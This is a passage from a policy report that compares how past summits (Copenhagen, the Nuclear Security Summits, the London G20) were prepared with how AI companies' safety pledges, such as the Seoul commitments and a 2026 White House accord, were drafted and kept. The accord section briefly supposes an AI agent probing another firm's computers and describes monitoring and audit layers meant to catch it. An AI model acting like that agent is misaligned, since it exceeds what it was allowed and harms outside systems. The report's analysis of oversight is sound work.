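The announcement did not settle the wider negotiation. A month later, talks in Lima made slow progress, and the old division between rich and poor countries remained (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). The Paris draft was still full of bracketed, unresolved text when the final round opened.

France handled the remaining disagreements differently from Denmark. Tørstad describes short, continuous meetings with every delegation, in which French officials mostly listened. The officials circulated a new draft each morning and linked the changes to what delegations had told them. They gave some drafting jobs to countries that had obstructed earlier talks. France promised "no surprises". It had leaders speak at the opening and leave the drafting to ministers and officials.

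Tørstad puts too much weight on procedure in blaming it, rather than the substance of the dispute, for Copenhagen's failure. China would not accept a global emissions figure in 2009 but was willing to announce a peak for its own emissions five years later, so the substance had changed as well. Countries in Paris were also approving targets they had chosen themselves, which made agreement easier but did not guarantee that the targets would add up to enough. Governments therefore agreed to revisit them every five years.

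### The Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–2016

Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits to keep terrorists from obtaining material for a nuclear weapon. Forty-seven countries attended the first, in Washington in 2010, and others followed in Seoul, The Hague and Washington again.

Officials prepared the joint communiqués in the usual way. Sherpas met three times before the first summit, and their deputies held several more meetings, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Diplomats told the Los Angeles Times that American officials had concentrated on common ground and smoothed over differences (*Nuclear summit is expected to sidestep touchy subjects*). The communiqué was mostly finished days before the leaders met. South Korea circulated a draft nine months before the 2012 summit, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2011) reported.

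The new part of the process was the "house gift", a specific action to improve nuclear security that the host asked each government to pledge. The country's leader or a senior official announced the pledge at the summit, and the other governments expected to hear about progress at the next one two years later. No other country had to approve the pledge, so none could weaken it. Ukraine, for example, promised to give up half of its highly enriched uranium by the end of 2010 and the rest by the 2012 summit. The last of it left the country in March 2012, two years before the conflict over Crimea.

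From 2012, groups of countries also brought "gift baskets", joint pledges on subjects such as smuggling or information security. Between three and 35 countries signed each one (Cann, Davenport and Parker, *The Nuclear Security Summit*, 2016). Some baskets had their own reporting rules. The one on information security listed 13 voluntary actions, and its organisers published a table showing which countries had carried out each action. The Arms Control Association (2024) thinks this openness contributed to the high completion rate.

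#### How many pledges governments completed

The completion figures come from two American non-governmental organisations, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security. The Arms Control Association (2011) estimated that governments had completed about 60% of 54 pledges on a White House list after one year. In March 2012, just before the second summit, *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Balza, 2012) put the figure at about 80% of 67 pledges. The 2016 report puts it at more than 90% by the same summit. In a later account, the Arms Control Association reported that more than 80% were complete and another 10% were in progress, so the 90% figure may include unfinished work.

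Governments made more than 935 commitments across all four summits. The Arms Control Association says it is difficult to give an exact completion rate because some pledges changed over time and countries reported on them differently. It found that by early 2018 governments had completed or made progress on nearly all of them.

Governments never made an official count. *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation* (Cann 2012) reports that some governments resisted a common reporting form at a sherpa meeting in Buenos Aires in November 2010, and that the organisers dropped it. The researchers relied mainly on public documents. Both organisations also supported the summits' aims, so borderline cases call for some caution.

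A bigger problem is that the rate includes actions that governments had already taken. Britain received credit for ratifying a treaty in September 2009, seven months before the first summit. Chile had also fulfilled its pledge to remove all 18 kilograms of its highly enriched uranium by the time the summit opened, but the shipment left only weeks before, despite a magnitude 8.8 earthquake during the preparations, and the approaching summit may have sped it up. The only pledge on which Cann found no progress was Kazakhstan's promise to "consider" a training centre.

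Countries also tended to promise what they already expected to achieve. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Security Summits Welcoming Strangers Bearing Gifts* asks whether the method mainly brings forward easy actions. It probably did in many cases, but easy actions can still be worth taking. Between 2010 and the end of 2015, the number of countries with material suitable for a nuclear weapon fell from 32 to 24.

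The restricted guest list later made it harder to win support from countries that had not been invited. Organisers opened 11 of the gift baskets to every member of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. By mid-2021, ten had attracted only one to three new signatories each, mostly countries that had attended the summits. Rafael Grossi, then a senior IAEA official, said uninvited countries objected to taking instructions from "a club of 53 nations".

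### The London G20, 2009

The G20 leaders met in London in April 2009, during the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. After their first summit, five months earlier, they had set up four working groups on financial regulation, cooperation between regulators, the IMF and the development banks. A rich country and an emerging economy jointly led each group. Britain now cites these groups as the model for the AI agreement it wants at the G20 in 2027.

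Preparation for the 2009 London G20 summit covered many subjects. *Plans for the London G20 Summit 2009* (Guebert, 2009), published three days before the summit, has sections on tax havens, hedge funds, bank supervision and reform of the IMF. In *The G20 London Summit Commitments*, Guebert later counted 88 commitments in the leaders' text.

Prime Minister Gordon Brown drew most attention to a single figure, a $1.1 trillion programme to restore credit, growth and jobs. Chris Giles of the Financial Times took it apart in *Numbers mask lack of specifics*:

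| Part of the programme | Headline amount | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to the IMF | $500 billion | Little. Japan had offered $100 billion in November and the EU €75 billion in March. The United States, China and Saudi Arabia made no new commitment. |
| Special Drawing Rights, a reserve asset that the IMF creates | $250 billion | All of it, but 44% would go to the seven largest rich economies. |
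| Trade finance | $250 billion | $3–4 billion. The rest was an aspiration for how much trade this would support over two years. |
| Lending by development banks | $100 billion | Much of it, although the banks were bringing some lending forward and would borrow much of the money. |

Giles concluded that the new commitments totaled less than $100 billion, most of which would have happened without the summit. Amandla's *G20's trillion dollar magic tricks* (2009) was less severe, putting new or guaranteed resources at under half of the total. Giles's figure evidently leaves out the $250 billion in Special Drawing Rights, which probably explains much of the difference.

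The London summit still got Germany to accept the creation of more Special Drawing Rights, which it had long opposed because poor countries could use them without conditions. The IMF distributed them that August. Combining older offers into one total may also have reassured frightened markets, although that is hard to measure. Giles considered banks' bad loans the big missing element, and on these the leaders only reaffirmed a framework from mid-March.

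Supporters of the London G20 summit sometimes overstate what its preparation achieved. Brookings' *The April 2009 London G-20 Summit in Retrospect* (2010) says that coordination beforehand led G20 countries to provide $5 trillion in stimulus. According to Giles, the British Treasury had described that figure as the total increase in government borrowing from 2008 to 2010. Governments borrow more in any recession because tax revenue falls, so much of this increase would have happened even if nobody had met.

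The same accounting would be useful for an AI summit. A government could announce a testing institute, a safety fund and a set of company pledges as one package, even though each had already appeared in a press release. To judge the package, readers need to know when each part first became public and whether anyone changed it to get the agreement.

### Hanoi, 2019

Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Hanoi in February 2019 with the main question unsettled: how much of its nuclear programme North Korea would give up in return for how much sanctions relief. Envoys had met in the preceding weeks, but the North Korean side had little authority to discuss nuclear weapons. The two leaders ended the summit early, without an agreement. Trump said Kim had wanted all sanctions lifted, while North Korea's foreign minister said his country had asked for only some to be lifted. More preparation might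 not have produced a deal, but it could have revealed how far apart the two sides were while there was still time to negotiate before the leaders travelled to Vietnam.

### Did preparation make the difference?

A difficult problem can both stop officials from agreeing on a text and make the summit fail, so Copenhagen and Hanoi might have failed however well officials had prepared. In Copenhagen, countries were dividing up large costs, and Obama had little room to offer more because Congress had not passed a climate law. By contrast, almost every government at the nuclear summits already wanted to keep uranium away from terrorists. In London, all the leaders faced the same financial crisis and had strong reasons to announce something.

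Copenhagen is better compared with the next UN climate conference, in Cancún in 2010, where countries did reach an agreement. In *The management of multilateral negotiations*, Monheim (2015) argues that the countries' interests and power had barely changed in a year, so the way the hosts ran the talks explains much of the difference. He interviewed 55 negotiators, officials and observers. All of them said the Copenhagen process was not transparent, while 76% called Cancún's transparent.

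Mexico had promised that there would be "no Mexican text" and let any country join the small drafting groups. On the last day its foreign minister did release a compromise text, and the delegates gave her a standing ovation. Evidently they could accept a host's draft if they knew where it had come from. She then overruled Bolivia, the only country still objecting.

This is the best evidence in these cases that how a host prepares matters, but it has weaknesses. The interviewees knew how each conference had ended, and people tend to think better of a process when they like its result. Many also told Monheim that they had built on the compromises in the Copenhagen Accord, and others feared that a second failure would end the UN talks. Some of the preparation for Cancún had therefore happened at Copenhagen.

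At the nuclear summits, the same governments made joint promises in a communiqué and individual promises known as house gifts. The researchers did not try to measure compliance with the 2010 communiqué, which was full of phrases such as "as appropriate", but the house gifts were specific enough to count. Officials had prepared the communiqué thoroughly, so its vagueness probably came largely from the need for everyone to agree. The house gifts may also have been easier to keep, because each country chose its own.

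How hard a host prepares is a poor guide to the outcome. Meilstrup calls Denmark's preparations the most ambitious and thorough by any host of the UN climate conferences. They went wrong partly because the countries whose consent Denmark needed had not helped to write its draft agreement. Denmark had also raised expectations so high that a modest agreement would have looked like failure.

### What carries over to AI

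Because there are few leading AI developers, an agreement on frontier AI could start with just the United States and China. Copenhagen required the consent of 193 parties, and the conference did not adopt the accord even after all the major powers had agreed to it. The 2014 climate announcement, in which the American and Chinese governments each announced their own measures at the same time, is a useful precedent. But both governments regard AI as a source of military and economic power, so each has more reason than with climate to fear that restraint will help the other. They would also need to involve other countries early to avoid the resentment that the nuclear summits caused.

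Private ownership makes it harder for a leader to promise results. Chile's government could send its uranium abroad because a state commission held it. Companies own most frontier models, so a government can promise only what it can buy or get companies to do through law or persuasion. The American climate target of 2014 had the same problem. It depended on unfinished rules for power plants that would have to survive in court, and the Supreme Court suspended the main rule in 2016. A government would make its AI pledge more believable by naming the law or contract it would use to carry it out.

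AI also changes faster than the subjects of these older summits. South Korea could circulate a draft on nuclear security nine months early because uranium would be just as dangerous when the leaders met. A list of dangerous AI capabilities might be out of date after nine months. Officials could instead agree on who will update the list and how often, but the Paris Agreement's five-year cycle would be much too slow.

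The most serious difference is probably that AI commitments are harder to verify. Inspectors can weigh uranium and watch it leave a country, but outsiders have no comparable way to confirm that a company has tested a model properly, or that it is not using a more dangerous one internally. In Copenhagen, a dispute over checks nearly prevented a deal between the United States and China, even though scientists can estimate carbon dioxide emissions from fuel use.

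Early AI pledges would therefore work best if they committed governments to actions that others can see, such as naming an office to receive incident reports or answering a test call within an agreed time. Governments would probably complete most of these pledges, but as with the house gifts, a high completion rate would not show how much safer anyone had become.

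## How are companies' safety pledges drafted before they are announced?

Many of the more precise promises about AI safety come from AI companies rather than governments. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies endorsed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had drafted in about a week. The Dumfries House Principles, launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, came out of two to three months of confidential talks that a British charity had organised.

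The drafts of all three texts still appear to be private. Journalists have established who wrote the accord, and outsiders can compare the final wording, but they cannot see which promises the companies removed.

| | Seoul commitments | White House Accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted the text | Not public | Zuckerberg, with help from Nvidia's chief executive and US officials | Companies, government and academics, through the Ditchley Foundation |
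| Length of talks | Not public | About a week | Two to three months |
| Who held back | No public list of refusals | Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign | No company formally signed |
| How the text changed | Not public | Not public | Not public |

### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea hosted the summit and announced the companies' commitments on its first day, 21 May 2024. The first 16 signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu AI from China. Neither host seems to have named any company that refused, so a company missing from the list could have declined or never been asked. Nvidia, for instance, was not on the list at first but joined later.

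The companies promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, nine months later. A safety framework is a company's account of which risks it tests for, what level of risk it will not accept and what it will do at that level. Suppose a company is training a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon. Under the Seoul commitments, it would go through these steps:

1. **Assess the risk.** The company tests how much help the model gives. It does this before releasing the model and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
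2. **Set a threshold.** The company decides what level of severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It might choose the point at which the model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus.
3. **Plan safeguards.** The company explains how it will keep the risk below the threshold, for example by training the model to refuse such requests and protecting it from theft.
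4. **Say what happens at the threshold.** The company describes in advance what it will do if a model gets that far, such as delaying the release while engineers add safeguards.
5. **Stop if the safeguards are not enough.** If the company cannot keep the risk below the threshold, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

The promise to stop is the strongest in the three texts. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, described it more narrowly in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, where she spoke of thresholds beyond which companies "won't release their models". The written promise also covers development, which matters because thieves could steal an unreleased model, or the company could use it internally.

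However, whether a company stops depends entirely on its own judgements. It chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. The text puts some limits on this freedom. Companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and take advice from trusted outsiders, such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". But they may keep details secret if publishing them would increase the risk or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

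Governments had no shared thresholds to offer the companies. Ministers did not promise to work on them until the second day of the summit, after the companies had promised to write their own.

Britain had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Anthropic published a framework built around dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind released its own on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. The Seoul text probably draws on these documents, because the steps are so similar. At least three of the 16 companies were therefore promising to publish something they already had, while most of the others had to write a framework from scratch.

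### The White House Accord

A more demanding plan circulated in Washington over the summer of 2026. Some senior officials wanted an independent body to test advanced models for security risks before release. The body would resemble FINRA, the private regulator that oversees American stockbrokers. The officials had discussed the idea with Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it. In mid-August Zuckerberg told Trump that he opposed it, according to Al Bayan's summary of a Politico report. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, had proposed a looser, voluntary arrangement modelled on the film industry's trade association. Elon Musk was among the supporters of Sacks's proposal.

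The accord began with a conversation about AI regulation at the state dinner for Xi Jinping in late September, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. Zuckerberg was talking to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, who was sitting next to him. According to NDTV's retelling, *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg next asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about principles that the big AI companies could agree on before their next meeting with Trump. Zuckerberg then sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped win them over.

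Five people familiar with the meeting gave Politico much the same account, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Two of them added that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the White House lunch on 29 September, where the executives agreed to it. All these sources are anonymous, and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but the basic account is fairly reliable because two news organisations reached the same conclusion about Zuckerberg's role.

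Trump signed the one-page document with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the president of OpenAI. Several other guests did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon are the most surprising non-signers, because both build AI models and had accepted the Seoul commitments. Neither seems to have explained its decision publicly. The published accounts do not mention anyone consulting independent researchers, campaign groups or other governments.

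Without Zuckerberg's first draft, it is impossible to tell what Huang and the officials changed. Under the summer plan, an independent body would have tested the models themselves before release. Under the accord, each company chooses its own outside assessor, who examines the company's controls. Zuckerberg had argued against the independent body, as had others, and then drafted the alternative. The administration may still return to the idea of an independent body, because the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

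#### The four layers

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord's main passages. They describe four layers of "controls and audits". Suppose one of the company's AI agents starts probing another firm's computers during a test:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in relation to cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. Here, monitoring software should notice the agent and cut off its access.
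2. **An internal checking team.** A team inside the company makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. It might stage a harmless break-in to see whether the software raises an alarm.
3. **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator carries out its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

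Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that banks and other public companies use similar arrangements so that managers are not the only people judging their own controls. Auditors in those industries usually have detailed rules to apply, but the accord names no auditors and sets no technical standards. It also has no common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

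The auditor is in a weak position because the accord calls for an assessment of whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An alarm that detects only the crudest break-ins could pass if it worked as the company designed it. Unlike the Seoul text, none of the layers requires a company to stop developing a dangerous model.

The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a prominent advocate of slowing down frontier development, called the accord only "a start". Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord was short and had few details, which made it easier for people with such different aims to support.

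#### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord as signed contained no dates. On 3 December, the six companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. The White House then published the following deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and CNA (2026) both reported:

| What each company is to do | Deadline |
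|---|---|
| Create an in-house team that keeps watch on the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say publicly how and when it will introduce its internal controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

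None of these dates had arrived by 6 December. They are a real improvement on the September text, and the government obtained them about nine weeks after the signing. But auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan notes, and the companies promised only to try to hold the board meetings. The order is also odd, because a company has to hire an auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. That could work well if the auditor helps to write them, although it would then be assessing controls against standards it had helped to write.

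### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026, King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland, to consider whether they could support a common set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that brings together leaders from the United States and Europe, then organised more talks. Representatives of companies, government and academia took part confidentially, according to *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The foundation does not appear to have published a full list of participants or an account of what each wanted.

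The text has ten principles, including that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans should make any decision to kill or convict someone or to deny them care. It also calls for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, AI that copies itself without permission and attacks on critical systems. These red lines go further than anything in the accord, but the principles do not assign specific tasks to individual companies. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reported that the foundation's aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

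#### Did the companies sign?

News reports described the companies' role in several ways:

- LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* reported that leading firms, including Nvidia, "have agreed" on the principles.
- The National described them as principles that the executives at the palace had "forged".
- Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), which cites the BBC and the PA news agency, reported that companies had helped to draft the principles and had agreed to them, but that none had formally signed.

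These reports are compatible. Most likely, the companies that took part in the talks accepted the final text informally and nobody asked them to sign it. Royal sources told PA that helping to draft the principles and attending the reception showed voluntary support. This is a generous interpretation of attendance, since going to a palace reception does not commit a company to anything. The guests also included representatives of Salesforce and the chip designer Arm, according to Freedom Bunker.

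Individual statements are slightly better evidence. George Osborne, a senior executive who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said in the launch announcement that companies had a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress", but his statement does not commit OpenAI to the ten principles. Hassabis also praised the initiative, but he had stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, so it is less clear that he was speaking for the company. Huang attended the September meeting but not the launch, where other people represented Nvidia.

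The safest conclusion is therefore that several companies helped to write the Dumfries House Principles and reportedly agreed to them, but none signed. When six named people sign a document, a journalist can ask each of them a year later what their company has done. Asked about these principles, a company could answer that it supported the general idea but never adopted the text.

### The G7 session at Evian

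Kirton described a plan for the G7 summit at Evian in June 2026 that kept companies away from the official text. Sherpas would settle the communiqué's wording before AI executives met presidents and prime ministers in a separate session. Executives could argue with the leaders in person, but any company that wanted to change the wording had to lobby officials earlier. At the White House three months later, executives helped write the text, and the president signed it the same day they agreed to it.

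The Evian arrangement gives companies less control over what governments promise. But it is a poor way to get promises from the companies unless officials have also prepared a text for them. An executive may say something reassuring in the meeting, but nobody can check it later without a public record of the words. Kirton's account predates the meeting, so it cannot show whether the executives changed any leader's mind.

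### How the pledges score on the test of substance

The table applies the report's working definition of a substantive commitment. It treats the accord's December deadlines separately because they changed the result.

| Pledge | Who | What | By when | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul: publish a framework | 16 named companies | A public document with risk thresholds | The Paris summit, February 2025 | Anyone can see whether the document exists |
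| Seoul: stop at the threshold | The same 16 | Do not develop or deploy the model | Whenever safeguards are not enough | Mostly through what the company discloses |
| Accord, as signed | Six named companies | Four layers of controls and audits | No date | An external auditor, reporting to a board committee |
| Accord, with the December deadlines | The same six | Form a team, hire an auditor and set minimum standards | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | No stated method for the public |
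| Dumfries House | Developers and users of AI in general | Ten principles | No date | No method |

Only the Seoul promise to publish a framework passes, because publishing the framework both keeps the promise and proves that it was kept. The accord's promise to hire an auditor would also pass if the companies agreed to name their auditors, which they could do in a sentence without revealing any commercial secrets. The Dumfries House Principles, which were never meant to be a list of tasks, fail on every count.

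The test can make the accord look better than it is. A company could hire an auditor by 31 December, give it very little access and still meet the deadline. The Seoul promise to stop is far more important than the promise to publish, but outsiders can hardly check whether companies keep it.

### Does companies' part in the drafting help or limit a pledge?

Officials drafting a pledge need companies to tell them which tests exist, how long those tests take and which safeguards users can easily get around. Without that help, a pledge might demand a test that nobody can yet perform. A company that has helped to choose the wording also can't easily complain later that it is impossible to follow. Mondaq adds that detailed government rules could soon be out of date. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the accord for its flexibility and welcomes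 the companies' freedom to choose auditors without a government licensing scheme.

Cato also argues that the accord may have more force than it seems to, because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. A precise promise would be easier to enforce than a vague one. An agency could show that a company had hired no auditor by 31 December, but would struggle to prove that its controls were not "robust".

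Good evidence also supports the opposite view, that companies agree only to what they already do. The signatories already had some of the accord's measures in some form or had promised them before, according to an Associated Press report in WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The same was true of the safety frameworks at Seoul, at least for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Zuckerberg, who drafted the accord, had opposed the stronger plan a few weeks earlier.

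A pledge based on existing practice can still change what some companies do, because the practice is rarely universal. At Seoul, most of the signatories had no published framework, so signing committed them to publish one, as three competitors already had. The accord could likewise commit any signatory without an independent board committee to set one up. Outsiders would need to know what each company was doing before it signed to measure this effect.

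Another pledge, the "Paris call for AI safety and security", suggests that the companies least willing to commit limit what the others promise jointly. Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, supported it along with Canada, France and four other countries, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go badly wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI thus promised more than the accord contains, at least on shutting systems down. The accord, which Google and Meta also had to accept, leaves that promise out. Neither Google nor Meta signed the Paris call, but their reasons are unknown.

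Weak wording has causes other than the companies. On the day of the signing, Trump said that his government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails", so he might have refused to sign a stricter draft even if Zuckerberg had written one. At Dumfries House, a charity ran the talks and academics took part, but the result was less precise than the accord. Involving more people evidently does not produce firmer promises if none of them are trying to get them.

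The companies' part in the drafting probably made the Seoul commitments and the accord easier to carry out but less ambitious. The limiting effect looks stronger in the accord, because its main author had opposed a known alternative. The Seoul text shows that companies will sometimes accept a promise that could require them to give up a product, as long as they get to decide when it applies. Officials preparing the next pledge could ask each company in advance which of the proposed measures it already takes, and publish the answers with the final text so that readers know which promises are new.

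## Are the promises kept?

Companies and governments have only partly kept their promises, as far as anyone has measured. By the end of 2024, AI companies had published evidence of doing about half of what they promised the White House in 2023. Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework, and several have since weakened theirs. G7 governments score 74% on their promises about AI and quantum computing. Each figure comes from a different scoring method, so they cannot show whether companies or governments are more reliable. They also don't show how much the companies and governments would have done without promising anything.

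### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and help people recognise AI-made content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what all 16 companies had done by 31 December 2024.

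The White House had not specified what would count as keeping these promises, so the researchers turned the wording into 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four questions, including whether a company takes steps to protect children. Two of the researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each company, using only material the company had published. They gave the same answer 76% of the time and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

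The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores also varied widely between topics:

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% | 84% among the eight companies that make such models; the others got credit automatically |
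| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored nothing |
| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 17% | Eleven companies scored nothing |
| Share risk information with governments (a single question) | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point |

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. A company may guard its model weights well and have good reasons not to describe how. Some of the 11 companies with no points for security hardly develop models, so the promise did not suit them. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three security practices, so companies can evidently disclose some of what they do without helping thieves.

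The scoring was generous in other places. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some child exploitation impossible to detect. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a US government consortium, whether or not they shared anything.

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's practices already matched the commitments better. If so, part of the score reflects which companies chose to sign first, rather than what signing led them to do.

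### Who published a framework after Seoul?

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025 is easier to check. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR is an American non-profit that tests AI models. In a separate list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it names 12 signatories with a framework and eight without:

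- 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, from China
- Mistral AI, from France
- Inflection AI, from the United States
- the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates
- IBM, which only summarised its existing AI governance
- Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on devices

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) also counts eight of 20 and points out that none of the three Chinese signatories has kept the promise. A more lenient judge might give IBM and Samsung partial credit, but their documents don't explain how the companies would manage severe risks from frontier models, as they promised at Seoul to do.

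The count appears not to have changed in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June, found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. In September, more than a year and a half after the deadline, Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) again found 12 developers with a published framework, so compliance was still 60%.

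In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. This may be a fair complaint about the grades, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the document it promised.

The Seoul promise also required more than publishing a framework. Just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept it. xAI had published a draft framework on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened.

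The frameworks are often too vague for anyone to judge whether a company follows them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest with 34%, Cohere's lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores do not mean that the companies broke a promise, because the criteria go well beyond the Seoul text. But the Seoul text does include risk thresholds, and every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could check.

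There is even less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had put most of its framework into practice, but this is the company's own account. When Stelling and colleagues scored the framework, it committed Anthropic to roughly yearly outside reviews of whether staff had followed the procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Fines may improve compliance, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

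### What if a company rewrites its promise?

Companies can edit their own frameworks, so a company can keep its promise to publish one while removing the most important parts. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that the company cited a collective action problem, in which a company that stops alone falls behind competitors that continue. In Seoul, companies promised not to develop a model whose risks cannot be kept below the threshold, with no exception for what competitors do, so the change is hard to reconcile with that promise. Anthropic still counts among the 12 companies that have published a framework.

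According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or cancelled promises to pause on their own. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, and Axios notes that several of its reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, which is good reason to be careful with its grades. But anyone can compare the old and new frameworks. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they supported having the option to slow or pause development. They would do so only if other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

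Zhu measured such changes more systematically by comparing 12 pairs of successive frameworks from seven companies. Zhu traced each commitment from the old version to the new one and recorded any change to its scope, strength or trigger, among other things. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in a way that mattered, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If these count as changes too, that 75% share falls to just under half.

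Two examples show what weakening looked like in practice:

- Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for instance to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new version kept "substantially" but dropped the figure and the years, while the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions.
- xAI had promised to have outsiders test its safeguards. Six months later, Stelling and colleagues found, it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications.

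Readers often can't learn about these changes from the company. Where a company had published an explanation of its revision, Zhu found that 64% of the important changes were missing from it or described too vaguely for a reader to tell what had changed. This was true of 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. For 30% of the important changes, the explanation did not mention even the general type of commitment involved. Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its commitment to pause alone, but did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 important changes in the same revision. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

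Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's own model, to help with the first round of coding and to check the results, and no second person coded the changes independently. The exact percentages could therefore shift if other people repeated the work. Zhu published the coding and the quotations behind it, which makes it possible for others to do so.

Researchers measuring compliance have to decide which version of a promise to use. If they always use the current text, a company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. They should save the version in force when the company made the pledge and report separately how it has changed. METR's *Published company policies* lists four more versions of Anthropic's framework since February 2026, so an outdated copy could easily mislead them.

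### How well governments keep G7 and G20 promises

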